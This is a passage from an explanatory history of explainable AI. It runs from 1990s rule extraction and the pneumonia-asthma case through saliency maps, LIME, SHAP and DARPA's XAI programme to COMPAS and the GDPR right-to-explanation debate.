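- Consistency means that rules extracted after different training sessions classify new cases in the same way.
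- Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

The survey also sorted methods by how they treat the network. Decompositional methods extract rules from individual units, pedagogical methods relate the inputs directly to the outputs, and eclectic methods combine the two. Zhou lists both Thrun's method and TREPAN as pedagogical, although Thrun's proofs require the network's weights. TREPAN needs only answers to its queries, so it could be used on any other kind of classifier. Researchers now call methods like TREPAN model-agnostic.

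Much of the later vocabulary of explainability was therefore already in use or had close equivalents. "Fidelity" is still a common word for faithfulness, and researchers would now call a TREPAN tree a surrogate. In *The truth is in there*, Tickle, Golea and colleagues (1997) distinguished explaining how a network reaches a specific decision from explaining everything it has learned, which corresponds to the modern distinction between local and global explanations. Craven uses those two words differently, with "local" for methods that go unit by unit and "global" for methods that treat the network as a whole.

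Rule extraction also had limits. Zhou reports a proof that extracting rules from a network is NP-hard in many cases, so no known method is guaranteed to do it in a reasonable time as the problem grows. None of the four criteria measures whether an explanation helps the person who receives it.

### Bayesian networks and film recommendations

Bayesian networks were easier to explain than neural networks. A Bayesian network represents quantities such as diseases and symptoms as points in a diagram, with links showing which quantities depend on which. It uses these links to calculate probabilities. As Craven notes, the points usually correspond to specific features of the problem, so a person can often read the diagram.

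Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, report that the "best explanation" in a probabilistic system often means the most probable set of values for its variables. For a patient with certain symptoms, it might be the disease most likely to have caused them. This explains the patient's condition, but a physician may also want to know how the program reached its diagnosis. Methods for explaining the reasoning either show how a change in one variable results from changes in its neighbours, or trace the main paths from the evidence to the conclusion through the diagram linking the variables.

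Researchers who worked on recommender systems tested explanations on users. In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000), Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl studied MovieLens, a website that used the ratings of people with similar tastes to predict how much a person would like a film. They asked 78 users to imagine they had a free evening and money for a cinema ticket. Each user saw 21 recommendations, each presented in a different way, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to see the film.

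A bar chart that grouped similar users' ratings into good, neutral and bad scored highest, with an average of 5.25. Two versions that gave no supporting information scored 4.51 and 4.53. Eight of the explanations scored lower than both, so a poor explanation could be less convincing than none. One of the eight, a more detailed graph that also showed how similar each of the other users was, scored 4.36.

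The second-highest score, 5.19, went to a statement of how often MovieLens had correctly predicted the user's tastes. That may be a good reason to rely on a recommendation, but it doesn't explain why the system chose this film. The experiment also measured how persuasive the explanations were, rather than whether users enjoyed the films. Confalonieri and colleagues list persuasion separately from helping users make good decisions and from letting them tell the system that it is wrong. A company that sells films has an interest in persuading customers whether or not they choose well.

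### Breiman's case for accuracy

The statistician Leo Breiman argued that his colleagues put too much weight on simple models. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), he contrasted statisticians who assume a particular equation behind the data with those who use whatever algorithm predicts best. His main example was his own method, the random forest, which trains many decision trees on varied samples of the data and takes a majority vote of their predictions. On one breast cancer dataset, a single tree misclassified 5.9% of cases and a forest 2.9%. He graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction.

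Breiman argued that a model's purpose is to provide accurate information about the world, and that a model which predicts poorly is an unreliable source of that information, however easy it is to read. He added that many simple models often fit the same data almost equally well. If a statistician picks five of thirty variables for an equation, several other sets of five may fit about as well, and each suggests a different account of which variables matter.

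He also thought that one could learn from a forest without being able to read it. He shuffled the values of one variable among the cases and measured how much the forest's errors increased, which showed how heavily the forest relied on that variable. On data about 155 hepatitis patients, the forest's error rate was 12.3%, against 17.4% for logistic regression, a standard statistical model, and the shuffling identified different variables as important than the regression did. This was a post-hoc explanation of the forest's overall behaviour, and it could not explain why the forest had made a particular prediction about an individual patient.

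David Cox, another leading statistician, replied in the same issue that people often need predictions about conditions unlike those in which the data arose. One of his examples was predicting how many fewer cancers the United States would have if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. He argued that such predictions become increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman's error rates do not show how well his models would predict under changed conditions, because he measured the rates on cases from the same source as the training data. A related worry had already led researchers on a 1990s pneumonia project to choose a simpler model over a more accurate neural network.

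### The state of the field in 2004

Lacave and Díez wrote their review because they were building a Bayesian network to diagnose prostate cancer and wanted it to explain itself. They were surprised to find so little research on explanation compared with other areas of AI. They described the existing work as isolated and seldom used in real applications, and judged that most expert systems of the time explained themselves even less well than MYCIN had some thirty years earlier.

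In the same year, Zhou called rule extraction from neural networks a hot topic. Both judgements can be right, since Lacave and Díez were reviewing expert systems and Zhou was writing for neural network specialists. Explanation could be an active subject in one research community and get little attention elsewhere.

The communities also defined success differently. Lacave and Díez define explaining as presenting something so that the receiver understands it, learns more about it and finds that it meets their expectations. This definition includes the user, whom the 1995 criteria left out. But it provides no way to check whether an explanation matches the system's reasoning, as fidelity was meant to do.

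### The first "explainable AI"

The term "explainable artificial intelligence" came from work on Full Spectrum Command, a computer game for training soldiers that the University of Southern California and a games company developed for the US Army. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) described the game in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*. In *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Core, Lane and colleagues (2006) credit these three with coining the term, though van Lent was an author of both papers. Few other papers used the term before 2017.

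In the game, an army captain plans a mission in a town and commands about 120 simulated soldiers. The program breaks each order into smaller tasks. When the captain orders a platoon to clear a building, the program assigns one squad to secure the perimeter and others to assault the building, then divides the assault by floor and room. Van Lent and colleagues wanted captains to see how their orders led to the soldiers' actions, partly so they would not blame the software for their own mistakes.

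The program logs these tasks and every shot, recording thousands or tens of thousands of events. After the mission, the captain can replay it, click on a soldier and choose from five questions about the soldier's platoon, covering its mission, its progress, how it has divided its soldiers, its casualties and its ammunition. The program answers by filling in a sentence template from the log. An answer might be that the second platoon's mission is to clear a building in two steps, securing the perimeter and assaulting the building.

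The system could not explain why the platoon had to secure the perimeter first, because its programmers had written down the order of the steps but not the reason for it. The first system called "explainable AI" thus explained tasks that people had written, and it had the same gap that Clancey and Swartout had found in medical programs more than twenty years earlier.

Early versions of the game could also explain what squads and smaller teams were doing. Van Lent and colleagues removed these explanations, partly to keep captains focused on their platoons and partly because the explanations revealed behaviour that did not follow army doctrine. Removing them also hid these faults in the program from trainees. An army evaluation in 2003 found that 60% of soldiers thought the game had high training value, but its results did not mention the explanations.

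Core and colleagues tried to supply the missing reasons in a later system that could work with different simulations. If a simulation includes the conditions and effects of each action, the system can use them to explain why a character acted. It can explain, for example, that a doctor needs supplies to treat patients. If the simulation contains only a fixed sequence of steps, somebody has to add the reasons by hand and update them whenever the sequence changes. When the researchers connected the system to a simulated doctor, they found errors in the simulation's description of the doctor's actions.

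## Accurate but opaque models and the first general explanation methods, 2012 to 2017

In 2012 a deep neural network, one with many layers of units, won the ImageNet contest in labelling photographs with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. A year later, Zeiler and Fergus wrote in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) that researchers still had little insight into how such networks worked or why they did so well. They saw this as a practical problem as much as a scientific one, because without that insight people could improve the networks only by trial and error.

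On the small datasets of the 1990s, a readable model often came within a few percentage points of a neural network's accuracy, so people who disliked opaque models could do without them. In image recognition, avoiding them now meant accepting an error rate more than 50 percent higher. Rule extraction offered little help because a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and a rule about any one of them would mean nothing to a reader. Researchers increasingly stopped trying to describe whole networks and tried to explain one output at a time, which turned out to be much easier.

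Medical researchers had meanwhile had a close look at what can go wrong with an accurate model that nobody can read.

### The pneumonia network

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and low-risk patients treated as outpatients, which is safer for them and also cheaper. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), neural networks were the most accurate models the project could train. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5. The networks scored 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but led by only about 0.02 on another.

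The project was also testing a less accurate program that learned readable rules. One of these rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the team took this rule to the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients with pneumonia at once, often to intensive care, and people with asthma probably noticed breathing trouble sooner than others. They were treated so quickly and aggressively that they died less often than other patients. Sending them home because a model predicted a low risk of death would have deprived them of the treatment that kept them alive.

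The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, since it had trained on the same kind of data. They could repair this in several ways, such as retraining the network without the asthmatic patients or removing the asthma variable, but they couldn't find out what else needed repair. They reasoned that pregnant women might also have received more aggressive care, which would lead the network to recommend sending them home too. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but through a single negative weight, which they could set to zero or make positive.

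Nobody looked inside the network, so the claim that it learned the asthma pattern is an inference, though a strong one. No patient was harmed. The case is important because a better accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The patients in the test data had received the same care as those in the training data, so rating asthmatics as low-risk improved a model's score.

### The 2015 model

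Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which described 14,199 patients by 46 features. They used a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M, which has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The left side is the log-odds of death, and β₀ sets the average risk. Each fⱼ is a learned curve for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features, such as age and cancer. The curves can take any shape, which makes the model more flexible than logistic regression, but their values are added together, so a doctor can plot each one and read off its contribution. Age contributes −0.27 for patients under 50, about zero at 70 and +0.35 at 86. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The pneumonia model had 46 single-feature curves and 10 pair terms.

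Caruana and colleagues compared its AUC with that of other methods, on these patients and on a much larger set of hospital records.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

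The 2015 comparison did not include a neural network, although Caruana later said that the GA2M was as accurate as the best networks the project had trained in the 1990s. On the larger task, the GA2M performed as well as LogitBoost. As in lending, this result comes from structured tables with named variables.

The new model also learned that asthma lowers risk, and it gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the rule learner had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care, but they had not yet confirmed it. The 1990s team had worried that their network had problems they had not found, and these patterns are the best evidence that they were right. If they had corrected the network only for asthma and then used it, it might well have sent patients with chest pain home.

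A doctor who spots such a curve can delete or redraw it, but whether to do so depends on the model's purpose. Caruana notes that an insurer setting money aside for future care wants the death rate of asthmatics as they are treated, so for the insurer the curve is correct. He advises against leaving such variables out of the training data, because a model trained without the asthma variable could still learn part of the pattern from a related one, such as wheezing, where it would be harder to notice.

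Caruana and colleagues also found patterns that they could not explain from the curves alone. Risk appeared to jump at ages 67 and 86. They wondered whether retirement and changes in insurance explained the jump at 67, but could not rule out chance. The curve for heart rate looked strange until they found that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate that way.

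Even an intrinsically interpretable model could be so large that it was easier to explain one prediction at a time. The model of hospital returns had 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to review, so Caruana and colleagues explained individual patients by their largest terms. For example, one patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning had been an inpatient 40 times, including 19 times in the past year.

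### Saliency maps

For image networks, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explained one prediction by measuring how sensitive it was to each pixel. A network gives every class, such as "dog", a score S for the image I. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the weights would show how much each pixel mattered. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but very close to a particular image I₀ it behaves approximately like one:

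S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Here w is the gradient. It contains one number for every pixel and colour, which gives the rate at which the score changes as that value changes. The saliency of the pixel in row i and column j is the largest of its three colour values, ignoring signs:

Mᵢⱼ = maxₖ |wᵢⱼₖ|

If a pixel has gradients of −0.6 for red, 0.2 for green and 0.1 for blue, its saliency is 0.6, the largest absolute value. Plotting saliency as brightness makes the most influential pixels stand out. Because the formula discards the minus sign, a bright pixel may be one where more red would lower the score for "dog". The calculation is fast because it needs only one pass of backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to adjust a network's weights.

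A saliency map shows which pixels would change the score most if altered very slightly. It assumes that the network is close to linear around the image, and it can miss evidence that the network relies on heavily. Suppose a score rises with the amount of visible fur until fur fills a tenth of the picture, then stays flat. If half the picture is fur, a small change makes no difference, so the fur gets a saliency of zero. Zeiler and Fergus made larger changes by covering part of the picture and recording how the output changed. This requires a separate run of the network for each part.

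Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps by using them to find objects. Their network had learned from 1.2 million pictures, each labelled with the object's class but not its location. They took the brightest pixels in each map, extended them to neighbouring areas of similar colour and drew a box around the result. The boxes, drawn for the network's five best guesses, had an error rate of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet contest, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had been trained on object locations.

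This was impressive for a network trained without object locations, and it shows that the bright pixels tend to lie on the object. But it does not show that the maps are faithful, because if a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map will highlight the water and fail the test.

### LIME

Gradients are available only for models like neural networks, and explanations based on single pixels are hard to understand. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which avoids both problems. It is designed to explain any classifier using only the classifier's outputs. Like TREPAN, the 1990s program that imitated a network with a decision tree, LIME builds an imitation of the model, but only for inputs close to the case being explained.

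To explain why a classifier labelled a message "atheism", LIME works as follows:

1. It describes the message in terms a person can understand, here a list of which words are present. For a picture it uses patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies, each with some of the words removed at random.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the score.
4. It gives each copy a weight according to how similar it is to the original, so a copy missing one word counts for more than a copy missing twenty.
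5. It fits a simple weighted sum to the scores, using no more than a fixed number of words. The words and their weights are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as

ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where x is the case, f is the classifier and g is a candidate explanation. L is the error of g in imitating f on the altered copies:

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

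Here z is an altered copy, z′ is its list of words present and absent, and D is the distance between z and the original. The constant σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. The last term, Ω, penalizes complexity. In the paper's experiments it was zero for explanations within the word limit and infinite for longer ones, so LIME selected the most faithful explanation that was still short enough to read.

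Their main example was a classifier that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into "atheism" and "Christianity". It was right on 94% of held-out messages, but LIME's explanations attributed its predictions partly to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained without many of these accidental clues scored lower on the original messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). The usual accuracy test would therefore have led people to choose the worse classifier. When Ribeiro and colleagues showed explanations to people with no machine learning expertise, most could identify the better one.

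LIME estimates which parts of an input, when removed, most change the model's output near that input. The method assumes that a weighted sum describes the model well there, and that the chosen parts can express what the model is doing. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole picture, so no selection of patches can explain the label. The user must also choose how to measure similarity and how quickly an altered input's weight falls with its distance from the original, and different choices can produce different explanations.

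"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested the method's faithfulness on simple models that used at most ten words for any prediction, so that the words behind each prediction were known. LIME found more than 90% of those words. The same test cannot be run on a model opaque enough to need LIME, because the words it relies on are not known.

### Huskies and wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

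The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten pictures with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were correct, but the classifier labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches of the image that led to each answer, and answered the questions again.

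| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The increase in students who mentioned the snow is good evidence that the explanations helped them find this fault. The fall in trust is harder to interpret, because no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, and being asked the same question again may itself cause doubt. The students also never judged a good classifier, so it is unclear whether explanations would have lowered their trust in that too. The fault was also easy for LIME to display, because snow occupies distinct patches and anybody can see that it is not part of a wolf. A doctor looking at highlighted patches on a scan may not be sure which ones are irrelevant.

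### Shapley values

LIME finds its weights by fitting a simple model. Another approach is to treat the inputs as players cooperating in a game and divide the output fairly among them. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved the general problem of how to divide the gains from such cooperation fairly.

Suppose a credit model gives a score of 0.20 when it has no information about an applicant. Adding only her income raises the score to 0.35, adding only her debt raises it to 0.30, and adding both raises it to 0.60. The task is to divide the total rise of 0.40 between income and debt.

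The difficulty is that each input's contribution depends on which comes first. Shapley's solution is to average over every possible order:

| Order | Contribution of income | Contribution of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 | 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25 |
| Debt, then income | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.225 | 0.175 |

Income gets 0.225 and debt 0.175, which add up to 0.40. Income alone would raise the score by 0.15 and debt alone by 0.10, for a total of 0.25. The other 0.15 appears only when the model has both inputs, and the method splits it equally between them. A reader who sees only 0.225 and 0.175 cannot tell that the inputs interact.

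With M inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, where |S| is the number of inputs in S and v(S) is the model's score when it has only those inputs. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in the score when input i is added to S. With two inputs, the share is one half for each set, as in the example. The number of possible sets of inputs doubles with each extra input, from 4 for two inputs to more than a billion for 30.

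### SHAP

Several researchers had applied Shapley values to models before 2017. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, connected this work to LIME and other methods. They showed that six existing methods, LIME among them, all produce an explanation of the same form, a starting value plus one number for each input that is present. They then listed three properties that such explanations should have:

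- Local accuracy requires the numbers to add up to the model's output.
- Missingness requires an input that is absent to get zero.
- Consistency applies when a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. The input's number must then not fall.

Lundberg and Lee drew on earlier work in game theory to show that only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME, as Ribeiro and colleagues designed it, can violate local accuracy, consistency or both. Lundberg and Lee called their method SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations.

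The theorem made SHAP look like the one correct method, but it leaves an important choice open. A credit model normally cannot run with the debt figure missing, so somebody has to decide what "knowing only her income" means. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's average output for people with that income. Since this is difficult to calculate, their practical methods usually fill in the missing values from other people's data, as if the inputs were independent. They can simplify further by using average values, which gives the right answer if the inputs are independent and the model is linear. When inputs are related, filling in values this way creates unlikely applicants, such as one with a tiny income and a very large mortgage, and the explanation then depends partly on how the model treats them. Different ways of handling missing values give different numbers, and the theorem guarantees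 a unique answer only after the user has chosen one of these ways.

Lundberg and Lee also found a faster way to estimate the values. Kernel SHAP follows LIME's procedure but changes the weights on the altered copies. A copy that keeps s of the M inputs gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s inputs from M. For five inputs, copies that keep one or four get a weight of 0.2, and copies that keep two or three get about 0.067. LIME would give a copy with only one input left very little weight, because it is so different from the original. In Kernel SHAP it counts as much as a copy with only one input missing, because both show the effect of a single input most directly. The program also forces the numbers to add up to the output. Applied to the income and debt example, the procedure gives 0.225 and 0.175 again.

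To test SHAP on people, Lundberg and Lee asked online participants to explain simple models by hand. In one story, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned $5, a profit set by the highest score. Shapley values give them $3, $2 and nothing. The answers of 52 participants agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the alternatives, as did those of 30 others who explained a sickness score. Both tasks asked people to share out credit, which is the problem Shapley values were designed to solve. The results therefore show that SHAP matches people's sense of a fair division in small examples, but not that its numbers help anyone understand a model with hundreds of inputs.

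### Three answers about the same savings

Saliency, LIME and SHAP can produce different explanations of the same prediction without any of them being wrong. Suppose a lender's model adds up to 0.10 to an applicant's score for savings. The amount rises steadily until savings reach £1,000, then stays the same, regardless of anything else about the applicant. This applicant has £2,000. Half of other borrowers have no savings, and half have at least £1,000.

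The gradient for savings is zero, because another pound would not change her score. If LIME treats "removing" her savings as setting them to zero, it gives them a weight of about 0.10, which is how much her score would fall without them. SHAP gives them 0.05, because savings add 0.10 to her score and 0.05 to the average borrower's. An applicant deciding whether to save more needs the gradient, and one thinking of spending her savings needs LIME's figure. SHAP's figure helps explain why her score differs from the average.

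None of these numbers shows whether savings make people more likely to repay. *Predicting complications after hepatectomy for hepatocellular carcinoma*, a 2026 review of models that predict liver failure after surgery, likewise warns doctors that SHAP values describe how a fitted model uses a variable, and that changing the variable may not change a patient's risk. The review adds that the values can be unstable when predictors overlap, for example when a model includes both a blood test and a composite score based on it.

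SHAP would have had the same limit in the pneumonia project. If it had existed in the 1990s, the researchers could have run it on the neural network and would probably have seen that asthma lowered the predicted risk. They would still have needed a doctor to explain that the treatment was responsible, and someone would also have had to examine patients with chest pain.

### How widely people use them now

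Lundberg and Lee released their code for SHAP, and LIME was free software too, so researchers could add explanations to an existing model without rebuilding it. DARPA's programme also funded work on the subject. Later researchers found important failures in these explanation methods, but SHAP in particular has become a standard tool.

Its use varies greatly between industries and countries. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) surveyed 118 firms. Of those using AI, 81% applied some explanation method and 64% used Shapley values. In a survey that the Reserve Bank of India published in August 2025, only 15% of 127 institutions using AI had tools like SHAP or LIME. One reason may be that the Indian institutions mostly used simple models, which they preferred partly because they were easier to explain.

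The use of explanation methods is similarly uneven in medical research. Among reviews published in 2026, *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* found explanation methods in 22 studies, about a third of those it covered, and 21 of the 22 used SHAP. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* found them in 61 of 121 studies, but 9 used SHAP, while 45 used simpler rankings of which features mattered most. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found them in 40 of 213 studies, most often Grad-CAM, a later relative of saliency maps that uses gradients to highlight regions of a picture.

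Some scientists use these methods to study nature as well as models. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) searched 1,151 papers on interpretable machine learning and found 56 that used explanations for scientific discovery, 39 of them with SHAP. The search terms included "SHAP", which probably raised SHAP's share. These scientists face the pneumonia problem, since a pattern a model learned may come from how people collected the data.

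*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 practitioners who work with language models and other text systems. Eight had used SHAP-based methods and seven had used LIME, but only four of the 15 said that their explanation methods achieved what they wanted.

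## Government funding and legal duties to explain, 2015 to 2026

When LIME appeared in February 2016, explaining trained models was still mainly a concern of the researchers who built them. By the end of that summer, the European Union had adopted a data protection law with rules on automated decisions, American journalists had drawn attention to a secret score used in criminal courts, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, had announced a programme on explainable AI. DARPA wanted soldiers and analysts to know when to rely on an AI system, while the legal disputes were mostly about whether people could find out the reasons for automated decisions against them.

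### DARPA's programme

DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), described the problem as partly a result of AI's success. Early symbolic systems were expensive to build and worked poorly in the real world. The learned models that replaced them worked better but were harder to explain.

The programme was for end users rather than developers. One of DARPA's examples was an intelligence analyst who has to weed out false alarms from the recommendations of an algorithm that searches large amounts of data. Another was an operator who tests an autonomous system and must decide which missions to give it.

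The call suggested three strategies: changing deep networks so that they learned features with a recognisable meaning, training models that were interpretable from the start, and inferring a simpler model from the behaviour of a finished one. For the third, DARPA cited LIME, which was then six months old, so it was partly paying to extend work that had begun without it.

The call also described an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) illustrated this with a graph in which deep learning ranks highest for performance and lowest for explainability, while decision trees rank the opposite way. Gunning and Aha labelled the graph "notional", since it plots no measurements, and Rudin called it fictional. Interpretable models had matched the accuracy of opaque ones on pneumonia records and later did so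 on loan applications. The tension is more plausible for images and video, which DARPA's analysts often had to analyse.

Work on the DARPA program began in May 2017. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project* (Daigle, 2017) reported that the team led by Charles River Analytics, a Massachusetts company, had a four-year contract worth close to $8 million. The team's method identifies user-defined concepts inside a network, tests how the output changes when they are added or removed, and turns the resulting causal model into a short narrative.

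In a budget document, DARPA (2019) put the programme's cost at $17.4 million for 2018 and $18.8 million for 2019, and requested $26.1 million for 2020. But the programme's share of its budget line, which covered AI as a partner to human operators, fell from 25% to 16% over those three years because the rest of the line grew faster.

### What DARPA learned from its users

DARPA considered the measurement of explanations a research problem in its own right. Gunning and Aha describe experiments in which people perform a task under four conditions:

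- with the explainable system, but without its explanations;
- with the system and all its explanations;
- with only some of the explanations; and
- with a leading system that cannot explain itself.

Comparing the first two conditions shows whether the explanations help. The third can show which parts of the explanations matter, and the last whether people would have done better with an ordinary opaque model. The evaluators planned to measure users' satisfaction, their performance on the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should. They also planned to measure users' mental model of the system, for instance by asking them to predict what it would do next. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

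In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a DARPA presentation from July 2021, Turek counted 12,700 participants in the programme's user studies, about 10,800 of whom took part without a researcher supervising. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to be useful, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong.

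The last finding matters most for DARPA's purpose, because an analyst who can spot the machine's errors knows when to overrule it. Turek's summary gives no figures for the size of any of these effects. Users' preference for explanations is weaker evidence, because people can like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions.

Some individual projects had clearer results. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a tool that explained a diagnosis of collapsed lung by showing radiologists similar scans chosen to teach them how the algorithm decides. In a user study, the radiologists predicted the algorithm's answer better than they predicted the condition itself, which suggests that they had learned something about the algorithm rather than just reading the scan. Guided Zoom, a Berkeley technique developed for explanation, also improved performance. It checked whether the evidence behind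 an image classifier's decision resembled the evidence used in training, and corrected some of the classifier's mistakes, raising accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

Another Berkeley project let people give written advice to a self-driving car's software. Turek reports that this raised trust significantly more than explanations alone. But DARPA's original goal was for users to "appropriately trust" AI, and a rise in trust achieves that only if the trust is warranted. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), by participants in the programme, lists designing reasonable quantitative measures among the main difficulties of the user studies.

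### COMPAS and trade secrets

Defendants in American courts had a more urgent reason to want explanations. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Among defendants in one Florida county who were not charged with a new crime over two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Outsiders could check both claims against court records, but not how COMPAS calculated a score.

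Two months later, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled in the case of Eric Loomis, who argued that a judge should not have considered his COMPAS score at sentencing because he could not challenge a secret formula. The court allowed judges to keep using the scores, as long as a score did not decide the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits. One warning was that the company treated its formula as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighed the factors.

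The secrecy could make even a simple error hard to challenge. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner denied parole in 2016 after COMPAS rated him high risk. He found a wrong answer on his questionnaire, but without the formula he could not show how much it had changed his score.

COMPAS, which people often cite as an example of AI that nobody understands, is better described as a system its owner would not explain. Northpointe's guide for practitioners presents the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of five quantities, including age and history of violence. A person could calculate such a sum in a minute, but the guide does not give the weights. Rudin showed that a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS did, so accuracy was little reason to accept the secrecy.

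A court can order a company to reveal a formula, which would have solved Rodríguez's problem, but the same order would not have helped him if his score had come from a large neural network.

### The argument over a right to explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in April 2016 and in effect since May 2018, covers both kinds of opacity without distinguishing them. People can ask an organisation that makes automated decisions about them for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In June 2016 two Oxford researchers, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, wrote that the law would effectively create a "right to explanation", allowing people to ask why an algorithm had reached a decision about them. They presented this as an opportunity for computer scientists to design explainable algorithms.

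Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied within months that no such right existed. They separated an explanation of how a system works in general, which an organisation can give in advance, from an explanation of a particular decision, which it can only give afterwards. They granted that the GDPR required the first and made a legal case against the second:

- Article 22, on automated decisions, lets people obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision, but does not mention explanations. A right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, part of the introductory text, which helps courts interpret the law but does not create duties.
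- Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide information about the logic when they collect the data. There is no decision to explain at that point.
- Article 15 lets people ask later, but it uses the same words, so it probably requires the same general information.

They also pointed out that Article 22 applies only to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation might avoid it by having an employee approve each decision.

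The argument about Article 15 was the most open to challenge. In 2017 the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is "meaningful" only if it helps a person use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. A general description of credit scoring, for example, does little to help someone contest a lender's refusal.

### The ruling on Dun & Bradstreet

The EU's highest court settled much of this in February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer meaningful information about the logic involved. Another court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the EU court what the company was required to do.

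According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of their personal data it used and how. The explanation thus concerns a decision already made about a particular person, as Goodman and Flaxman had expected, and is meant to let that person challenge the decision.

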